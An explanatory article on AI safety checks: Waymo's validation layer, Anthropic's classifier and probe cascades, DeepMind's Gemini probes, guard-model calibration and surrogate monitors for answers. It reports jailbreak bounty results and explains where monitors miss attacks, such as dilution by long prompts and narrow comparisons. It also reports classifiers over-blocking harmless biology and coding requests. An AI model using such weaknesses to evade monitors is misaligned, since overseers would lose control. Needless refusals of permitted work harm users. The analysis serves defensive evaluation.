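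Waymo's driverless robotaxis use a check that is separate from the driving model but not simple. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths its generative model proposes. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called this layer "a separate, AI-based safety system". It uses techniques including reinforcement learning to test every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The physical limits may be easy to state, but an AI-based system that applies them can make its own mistakes, and engineers can't necessarily verify it as they could the braking rule.

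It isn't clear how independent the layer is, either. According to Waymo's December post, the foundation model behind its driving software also produces "signals for trajectory validation" and descriptions of nearby objects that help with safety checks. If the layer relies on those descriptions to find pedestrians, it could miss a pedestrian that the model misses. Waymo does not explain how much the layer depends on the descriptions or what other information it uses.

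Waymo has a commercial reason to emphasise the check. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour it over newer rivals because of its long head start.

In the December post, Waymo reported less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. That figure covers the whole system, including its sensors, maps and main driving model, so it doesn't isolate the validation layer's contribution. Neither Waymo nor NVIDIA reports in these posts how often its check intervenes, how many interventions are unnecessary, or how many dangerous plans the check misses. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate either check's catch rate, false-alarm rate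 or alarm precision.

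## How well do small classifiers guard large language models?

The braking rule checks whether the car could still stop after a command, without working out which command is best. Checks on large language models simplify the problem in the same way. A request for advice on cleaning a kitchen has thousands of acceptable answers, so if a surrogate predicted one of them, its prediction would differ from nearly all the others. But a classifier can estimate the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether an exchange gives dangerous help.

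Because these classifiers screen for harm, accurate instructions for making a nerve agent count as an error, but a wrong date for the French Revolution does not. The catch rate is therefore the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags, and a high catch rate is not evidence that the large model's other answers are true.

Someone also has to define what the classifier checks for. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Constitutional Classifiers* with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the large model may and may not help with. Under their chemistry list, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes harmful and harmless exchanges based on the list, and the researchers train classifiers on them. If the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

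### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes thousands of activations for each one. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the a's are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled exchanges. A score z of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −4 gives 2%.

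A single token can get a high score by accident, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, train their probe on the average score over 16 consecutive tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the high-scoring token alone would give a probability of 99.97%, but the average is −3.25, which gives 4%. Sixteen tokens that each score 2 still give 88%. In use, the researchers replace this average with a running average that gives older tokens less weight, because the running average requires storing only one number.

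Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score while the answer is still being written. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the averaged score. A position that scores 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4, so the harmless opening barely affects training. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training corrects it. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

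The large model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only a weighted sum of them. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared it with two language models trained as classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third as large. All three used thresholds that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through fewer harmful answers than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the larger one, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

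### From two language models to a probe

Both papers come from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its 2025 design used two language models as classifiers. One classified the user's prompt, and the other scored the answer after every token and stopped the answer if the score passed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues' two best-known results come from different versions of this design. They offered people up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice. A later version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals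 by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the large model alone, but the researchers didn't put that version through the same human testing.

One reported attack on the prototype first looked like a full success. The surrogate classifier had detected it, but a software bug let through up to 128 more tokens before the output stopped.

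Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

- **Separate classifiers** for the prompt and the answer, as in 2025.
- **An exchange classifier**, which reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own.
- **A two-model cascade**, in which a small exchange classifier screens everything and escalates about 10% of traffic to one three times its size.
- **A probe cascade**, in which a linear probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

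The compute savings follow from the escalation rates. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two-model cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute, so the probe cascade takes about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much as the two-model cascade.

The researchers ran the probe cascade on real traffic in December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means scoring traffic without acting on it. Per million exchanges, the cascade escalated about 55,000 and flagged about 500 (0.05%) for refusal. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, so the cascade's precision is unknown, and it could be low because harmful requests are rare.

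Cunningham and colleagues contrast the probe cascade's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the exchange classifier and the two-model cascade each refused less than 0.04%. The probe cascade's clearest advantage is therefore that it uses less compute.

### Red-teaming results

In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

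| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 150% |
| Two-model cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 28% |
| Probe cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 3.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the probe cascade as the most robust of the four, but there are too few findings to show that it is more robust than the exchange classifier or the two-model cascade. The intervals in the table assume that findings occur independently and at a constant rate. If the probe cascade were as vulnerable as the two-model cascade, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 findings on average, and the chance of one or none would be 48%. Even at the rate for separate classifiers, that chance would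 be 12%.

The evidence that the newer designs as a group improve on separate classifiers is somewhat better. Together they had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newer designs would occur about 4% of the time.

These calculations also ignore differences between the campaigns. The systems guarded different Claude models. Before testing the two cascades, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes may have made the attackers more effective, in which case the counts understate how well the cascades work, but it could also have been harder to get answers to the new questions. The number of queries is also only a rough measure of effort, since a hundred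 attempts by an expert may test a system more thoroughly than ten thousand by a beginner.

Participants in the bounty programme found four universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that got all eight questions answered, against the separate classifiers, one against the exchange classifier, and none against either cascade. However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-model cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants had missed these in 569,000 queries, so their failure to find one for the probe cascade in 198,000 queries is weak evidence that none exists.

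### Why a probe adds to an external classifier

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe complements an external classifier, which runs as a separate model, even though the probe reads the large model's activations and so might be expected to share its failures. They ranked the red-teaming exchanges by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The two external classifiers' rankings were more alike than those of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier. The researchers conclude that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do.

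The improvement from combining scores is stronger evidence for this than the different rankings, since a noisier classifier would also produce a different ranking. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through fewer harmful answers than either did alone, and fewer than the two external classifiers together, which need more compute. The researchers chose the best mixing weights on the test data, which inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights did almost as well in the combination with the probe.

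A likely explanation is that the large model still represents the dangerous request accurately in these cases, because it couldn't give detailed help otherwise. A probe can detect that representation even if the model complies. If the model represented the request inaccurately, the probe might miss the danger too, but the answer would probably be less useful to the person asking. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

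The comparison also favored the probe. Both external classifiers were Anthropic language models trained on the same kind of data, so they were likely to fail on the same inputs. An external classifier from another developer might have added as much as the probe did.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Probes can fail badly on text much longer than their training examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long prompts that were mostly computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

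The simplest probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a long prompt dilutes a harmful passage. Suppose the passage has 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2 and the probe raises an alarm, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999 and the probe misses the passage.

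Kramár and colleagues tried several remedies:

- An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight in the average. It still dilutes the signal, because a million slightly weighted tokens can outweigh a hundred heavily weighted ones.
- A MultiMax probe uses only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns. Length no longer dilutes the signal, but a long prompt has more chances to contain a token with an accidentally high score.
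- A rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. The window limits dilution, and the averaging limits accidents.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at one similar to MultiMax.

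| Classifier | Catch rate, short prompts | Catch rate, long prompts | False-alarm rate, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 86% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 90% | 12% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 85% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 91% | 97% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 90% | 95% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 91% | 99% | 1.2% |
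| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 91% | 94% | 0.7% |

The attention probe caught 90% of attacks in short prompts, so testing on those alone would have hidden its failure on long ones. Training it on long prompts also fixed the problem but took 22 times as much compute. Another version of MultiMax caught every attack in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks generated by an automated red-teaming system. It raised false alarms on 11% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this probe and AlphaEvolve's, and no design was best on every test.

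They then combined a probe with a language model using two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and has the language model classify the rest. In Anthropic's probe cascade, by contrast, every suspicious exchange goes to the second stage, so the probe never refuses anything on its own.

One way to find good thresholds is to start by sending every prompt to the language model, then reassign the lowest- and highest-scoring prompts to the probe, beginning with those that add the least error per call saved. Some of these reassignments reduce the error, because the probe is right on some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

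Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another cascade beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars overlap, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data. Their error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator with other priorities might prefer a different cascade.

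Google has since deployed probes based on this research in Gemini. The paper covers only prompts, so its results may not apply to probes that monitor answers.

### Are guard models calibrated?

Cunningham and colleagues' thresholds depend only on how the scores rank exchanges. Calibration matters when an operator needs the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which cases a person should review.

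Most guard models' probabilities are unreliable. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for judging answers. Calibration also depended on which large model wrote the answers. Llama-Guard's error was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. An operator who replaces the large model therefore has to recheck the guard's calibration.

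A guard can be accurate and still badly calibrated. On adversarial prompts, a guard called WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of alarms that were correct into one number. With that F1, WildGuard must have been right on at least 86% of the prompts, so overconfidence can account for at most 14 points of the error. The rest must come from underconfidence, although the paper reporting these figures found that guards are generally overconfident.

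Newer guards are better, but the improvement is uneven. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an average calibration error of 8.75% for their LLaDA-Guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest existing guards. Most guards predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" after reading the text. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text itself would be under each label:

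s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

This makes the model account for the whole text, whereas other guards' scores often jumped when a single suspicious phrase appeared. On harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito, WildGuard raised false alarms 23% of the time and LLaDA-Guard 12%.

LLaDA-Guard converts s into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. An s of 2.2 then means a 90% chance that the text is unsafe. If only 1% of texts are unsafe, the same s means a chance of about 8%. An operator therefore has to correct the guard's probabilities before using them on ordinary traffic.

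Letting a guard reason before it answers can make its scores less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs only a label with one that first writes out its reasoning. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of cases a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the threshold, as with GPT-4o's coarse scores for emails. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the reasoning guard's catch rate fell by about nine-tenths.

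Training a guard to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text can also reduce its calibration error. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports reductions of 35% to 40% for Llama Guard models. The result depended on how the method combined the paraphrases' scores, and with simpler averages the error was still 23% to 29%.

### Classifiers in use during 2026

Anthropic's later publications describe much wider use of these classifiers, with many more false alarms. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared with the 0.05% of exchanges in December, because a session can contain many exchanges and these classifiers covered more subjects. When the new classifiers raised an alarm, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answered in place of Fable, much as the simple controller takes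 over in the Simplex design.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold is more likely to reach only harmless material. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

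The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. This suggests that most of the earlier alarms were for requests Anthropic considered acceptable.

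False alarms lowered Fable 5's scores in independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards interfered.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes the same basic design as the probe cascade. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity, then the probe and a trained language model together decide whether to block it. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, but it reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and considered jailbreaking the safeguards extremely difficult but possible.

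These publications give no catch rate for real traffic. To measure one, Anthropic would have to find out how many harmful exchanges its classifiers missed, for example by having people review a large random sample of the exchanges that passed. Since harmful exchanges are rare, even a large sample might contain none.

### Is the second stage still simple?

A linear probe is simple in that it needs little computation, but it isn't readable. An engineer could prove properties of the weighted sum it computes, but not of which texts produce which activations.

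The second stage, Claude Haiku 4.5, isn't simple in any of these senses. It is a large neural network that can write programs and essays, and training it to output one score doesn't make its workings easier to inspect. People can read the constitution used to generate its training data, but they can't tell from it how the classifier will apply those rules to a new case. Designers also have a reason to give up simplicity, because Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust.

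The classifier's task is simple. It has to recognise dangerous help, which takes less skill than giving it, and engineers can test it on thousands of labelled exchanges. The evidence for its reliability therefore comes from those tests, whereas the verified controller in a Simplex design has a proof. It makes more sense to regard the probe as the surrogate and the fine-tuned language model as the more compute-intensive check to which the probe escalates. In Anthropic's December trial, the probe alone cleared 94.5% of exchanges, so any harmful ones among them never reached the more capable classifier.

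## Can a simple model check open-ended answers?

A classifier can flag text that gives dangerous help, but an operator may also want to know whether the text is correct. Comparing the text with a surrogate's own answer works badly, because two correct answers can be worded differently. If the large model writes "The treaty failed because nobody could enforce it" and the surrogate writes "There was no enforcement mechanism", the two agree. A check that compares wording would still raise an alarm, as it would for nearly every output. It would catch nearly all errors, but its alarm precision would be about the same as the large model's error rate.

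Comparing meanings avoids this problem, but it takes a fairly capable language model to recognise that two paragraphs mean the same thing. Engineers have therefore looked for checks that don't need a second answer for comparison. The surrogate can score the large model's answer, predict success from features of the question and answer, or check one part of the answer that a program can extract.

### Borrowing a weaker model's confidence

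An early method ignored the large model's answer. In 2023, users of GPT-4 and Claude could not see the probabilities these models assigned to their answers. They could ask a model how confident it was, but the replies were crude. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, found that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of their questions.

As a substitute, they had Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, answer the same questions. They threw away Llama 2's answers and used the probability it assigned to each one as the confidence score for the other model's answer. Llama 2 was right on 58.8% of the questions.

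| Large model | Accuracy | AUROC, its stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 2's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Claude v1.3 | 65.5% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.65 | 0.66 |

For GPT-4, the improvement in AUROC is tiny. Shrivastava and colleagues emphasise another measure, accuracy on the most confident answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs. On that measure, Llama 2's probabilities scored 82.1% and GPT-4's stated confidence 80.5%, while random scores would get 73.5%. Llama 2's probabilities did better on 9 of the 12 question sets. Adding 0.1% of Llama 2's probability to GPT-4's stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.69, because it broke ties among the many answers with a stated confidence of 0.9.

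The method works because the same questions are hard for both models. Llama 2's correct answers had a correlation of 0.39 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.19 for a smaller Llama 2, which was a worse surrogate. The method depends on shared errors, which weaken a check based on disagreement. The drawback is that the score is the same whatever GPT-4 answers, so it can't expose a slip on an easy question. All 12 question sets had fixed answer options, so the results provide little evidence about free-text answers.

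### Cross-model perplexity

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, score the words that the large model actually wrote. The surrogate processes the question and the answer together, in one pass, and assigns a probability to each token of the answer given everything before it. Cross-model perplexity (CMP) summarises how surprising the answer was to the surrogate:

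CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens))

The sum runs over the T tokens of the answer. If the surrogate gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.16. If the middle token is instead a wrong date to which the surrogate gives a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 4.98, which could trigger an alarm.

The surrogate doesn't have to write an answer, but the large model's wording still affects the score. A correct answer with an unexpected word in the middle could also score 4.98. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this and offer a second score that is less sensitive to phrasing, cross-model entropy (CME). It measures how widely the surrogate's probability is spread over possible next tokens at each position, averaged over the answer. If the surrogate gives "1941" a probability of 99% and the large model writes "1942",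 the perplexity is high but the entropy is low. The entropy is high when the surrogate's probability is spread evenly over ten different years, whichever year the large model writes.

The researchers tested both scores on seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The table gives each score's average AUROC over 14 or 15 pairs of models and includes the entropy of the large model's own probabilities for comparison.

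| Questions | Longest answer | Large model's own entropy | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 1 token | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA, with a source passage | 8 tokens | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 8 tokens | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K, worked maths problems | 256 tokens | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The best result is on MMLU, the least open-ended task. Each answer is a single letter, so the perplexity is 1 divided by the probability of that letter, and wording can't affect it. On GSM8K, the only test with long answers, the gain over the large model's own entropy is 0.04. On trivia questions answered from memory, the large model's own entropy is the best of the three signals.

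GSM8K solutions end in a number, so a program can compare them directly. When the surrogate solved each problem itself and a program compared the final numbers, the AUROC was 0.90. Solving each problem takes much more computation than a single pass over an existing answer, but the result suggests that when a program can extract part of an answer, comparing that part works much better than scoring the whole text.

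In every pair, the surrogate was also at least as accurate as the model it checked, and often far more accurate. Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU a differently trained model of the same size is good enough, but models of the same size can differ in accuracy. The highest AUROC on MMLU, 0.90, came from a surrogate with 72% accuracy checking a model of similar size with 56%. In the five cases across MMLU and the two versions of TriviaQA where the two models' accuracies were within five percentage points, CMP's AUROC averaged only 0.56, compared with 0.76 for the large model's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana did not test surrogates that were less accurate than the models they checked, although simple surrogates usually are.

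### Predicting success from varying answers

A much simpler surrogate can do well if it gets informative inputs. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, use a logistic regression, which has the same formula as a linear probe. Its inputs are measurements with names instead of activations, so a person can read the weights. The method needs no access to the large model's internals:

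1. Ask the large model the same question several times. Then ask it again after changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as paraphrasing the prompt, reordering or repeating sentences, or removing words like "the".
2. For each kind of change, count how many different meanings the answers have and measure how much their wording overlaps.
3. Do this for about 1,000 questions with known answers, and fit the weights to predict when the large model is right.

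On four sets of questions, the surrogate's AUROC for GPT-4's answers was between 0.91 and 0.96, and its calibration error was at most 0.02. Its weights show that it relied most on the overlap among repeated answers to the unchanged prompt for trivia questions and for one of the two sets of questions about a passage. For the other passage set, it relied most on the overlap after reordering the passage's sentences. A surrogate fitted to a Llama model's answers had an AUROC of 0.94 for GPT-4's answers to the same trivia questions, so an operator who replaces the large model might be able to keep the surrogate.

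Results were much worse for summaries, which are closer to open-ended writing. The AUROC fell to between 0.57 and 0.77, and the calibration error reached 0.20. BART and Pegasus, which wrote the summaries, are old models, but the labels may be a bigger problem. Pedapati and colleagues counted an output as correct if its ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, was above 0.3. The difficulty of comparing wording therefore affects the training labels instead of the runtime check. "The war ended in 1944" would count as correct if the reference were "The war ended in 1945", because four of the five words match, while a good summary in different words could count as wrong.

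The surrogate takes almost no computation, but the large model has to answer each question about 25 times. A large model that repeats the same mistake every time will look reliable, which is also a problem for SGPU, the Gaussian process that uses several sampled answers.

### Reducing a text to one question

A program can test some parts of an open-ended answer directly, for example by running any code it contains. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a good verifier as one that is accurate, inexpensive and hard to game, and argues that such verifiers exist today only for formal domains, such as mathematical proofs, program execution and the rules of games.

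In other domains, engineers can have the simple model answer one narrow question about the text. Burleigh (2026) tested this approach at Khan Academy in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, using 1,200 conversations in which students explained their maths to a chatbot. Small language models judged whether a student had met one specific criterion and stated their confidence in that judgement. A surrogate that checks a large model's explanations would face a similar task, although the texts in this study came from students.

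Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the majority of three human raters on 91.7% of decisions, almost as often as the larger Claude Opus 4.6 (92.9%). Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini's score was low partly because it gave only three different confidence values. Sending the least confident 7% of Haiku's decisions to Opus cost 76% less than using Opus for everything, and the drop in agreement with the human raters was small enough to be due to chance.

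Narrowing the question left some ambiguity. The human raters disagreed with one another on 10% of the decisions, and the AUROCs on those fell to between 0.51 and 0.62. Escalation doesn't solve this, because there is no correct answer for a larger model to find when the criterion is unclear.

### How much one answer can reveal

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how much it helps to tell a monitor what to look for. The task imitates an assistant that serves many customers. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The exchange is clean if the detail belongs to the user and a leak if it belongs to another customer. A monitor sees the request and the reply, then approves or blocks the reply.

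If the leaked detail is another plausible address, the reply contains no evidence of a leak. If the reply is "your delivery address is O+", the assistant has given out a blood type, and anyone who knows what an address looks like can tell that something is wrong. Xu proves a limit that covers both cases and everything between them:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks a monitor catches and the share of clean replies it approves, so guessing scores 50%. TV is the total variation distance between clean and leaked replies, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two. Approving a reply is such an event, so the monitor's approval rates for clean and leaked replies can differ by at most TV. Balanced accuracy equals 1/2 plus half the difference between these rates, so it can't exceed 1/2 + TV/2. For example, a monitor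 that approves 90% of clean replies and 30% of leaks has a balanced accuracy of (70% + 90%)/2, or 80%. The best possible monitor approves a reply whenever clean exchanges produce it more often than leaks do.

The limit applies to any monitor that sees only one exchange, however capable it is. In the experiment, TV equals the share of leaks that show the wrong kind of detail. If a quarter of them do, the best monitor catches that quarter with no false alarms and scores 62.5%.

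Nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, served as monitors. They scored about 50%, the best possible result, when no leak showed the wrong kind of detail. When every leak did, the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that looked up each detail in a list of valid values scored 100%. More capable models did not do noticeably better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of capability.

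Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated detail was of the right kind for the request. The average score of the seven models tested rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The instruction made no difference when the reply contained no evidence, as the theorem implies. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

The program had an advantage, since it had the lists of valid values. To separate lack of knowledge from failure to use it, Xu splits a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts:

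shortfall = (1 − TV)/2 + (TV − TV′)/2 + ((1 + TV′)/2 − balanced accuracy)

TV′ is the largest difference that a monitor with a given level of knowledge could detect. The three terms are evidence missing from the reply, evidence this monitor doesn't know enough to recognise, and evidence it could have used but didn't. Noticing a blood type in place of an address takes only common knowledge, so TV and TV′ are both 1, and the models' entire 39-point shortfall comes from evidence they could have used but didn't.

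### Running the request twice

When a single reply contains no evidence, a monitor can get more information from a second run of the same request with different data for the other customers. If the stated address changes, it probably came from another customer. The table gives the average balanced accuracy with and without an explicit rule for comparing the values. The last row comes from six models.

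| Information given to the monitor | No rule | With comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run only | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true detail | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the models had to imagine the second run. Their imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, because they usually repeated the value they had already seen. With the true detail and a rule, every model was perfect, and a few lines of code could then do the same job. The result held up fairly well on replies from a real security flaw in a production server, where models given the second run and the rule scored over 90%. It was less reliable for sycophancy (answers that change to suit the user's opinion), where the average was 83.9% but one model that did well on leaks scored 50%.

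A language model's wording varies from run to run, which makes its replies harder to compare. Xu proves that detecting a difference of size ε between two sets of varying replies takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε², so halving the difference quadruples the runs needed. Comparing only the stated detail avoids the need for most of these runs. Each kind of detail had four possible values, so two runs with a leak show the same value by chance a quarter of the time, which limits balanced accuracy to 87.5%. With four runs the limit is 99.2%, and the monitors reached it.

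Xu's first benchmark illustrates the risk of using language models as checkers. Two leading models judged all 40 of its handwritten examples to be free of clues, but a simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Fixing this overturned three of the paper's original findings.

### The cost of a narrow check

A check that compares only one detail of a reply misses leaks elsewhere in it. In another of Xu's tests, the leak could appear in either the requested detail or a passing remark. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks there and falsely flagged 0.9% of clean traffic, but they missed 98.6% of leaks in the remark. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the remark but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. If 1% of replies contained a leak in the remark, only about 1 in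 80 alarms from these broader monitors would be real.

A third theorem explains why this trade-off is hard to escape. Suppose a reply has m parts, a leak is equally likely to be in any of them, and each part varies innocently between runs with probability q. A check that compares s of the parts has

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)ˢ

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (s/2m)(1 − q)ˢ

Each additional part covers more possible leaks but adds another source of false alarms. The table shows the result for a reply with ten parts.

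| Parts compared | False alarms, q = 20% | Balanced accuracy, q = 20% | False alarms, q = 1% | Balanced accuracy, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 54% | 1% | 55% |
| 4 | 59% | 58% | 4% | 69% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 10% | 95% |

With 20% innocent variation, no choice of parts gets above 58%, but with 1%, comparing everything works well. Reducing innocent variation therefore helps more than choosing how much to compare. Engineers can reduce it by comparing extracted facts, such as an address or a price, which rarely change between runs. But someone has to think of each fact in advance. The theorem also assumes that the parts vary independently, which may not be true of real text.

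### When the large model improves

A better large model makes fewer errors, but those that remain are probably harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had each of 15 language models check the answers of 15 others and found that whether they caught a wrong answer depended strongly on which model had written it. More capable models made fewer surface-level errors, which are presumably the easiest for a simple surrogate to spot.

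Suppose a large model makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, 300 of them obvious and 200 subtle. A surrogate check catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After an upgrade, the large model makes 30 obvious errors and 150 subtle ones.

| | Before upgrade | After upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 180 |
| Errors caught | 310 | 57 |
| Catch rate | 62% | 32% |
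| Alarm precision | 77% | 37% |
| Errors missed | 190 | 123 |

Although the surrogate hasn't changed, its catch rate and precision have both halved. Users still see fewer errors than before, but an operator who keeps quoting the old catch rate will overestimate how much the check contributes.

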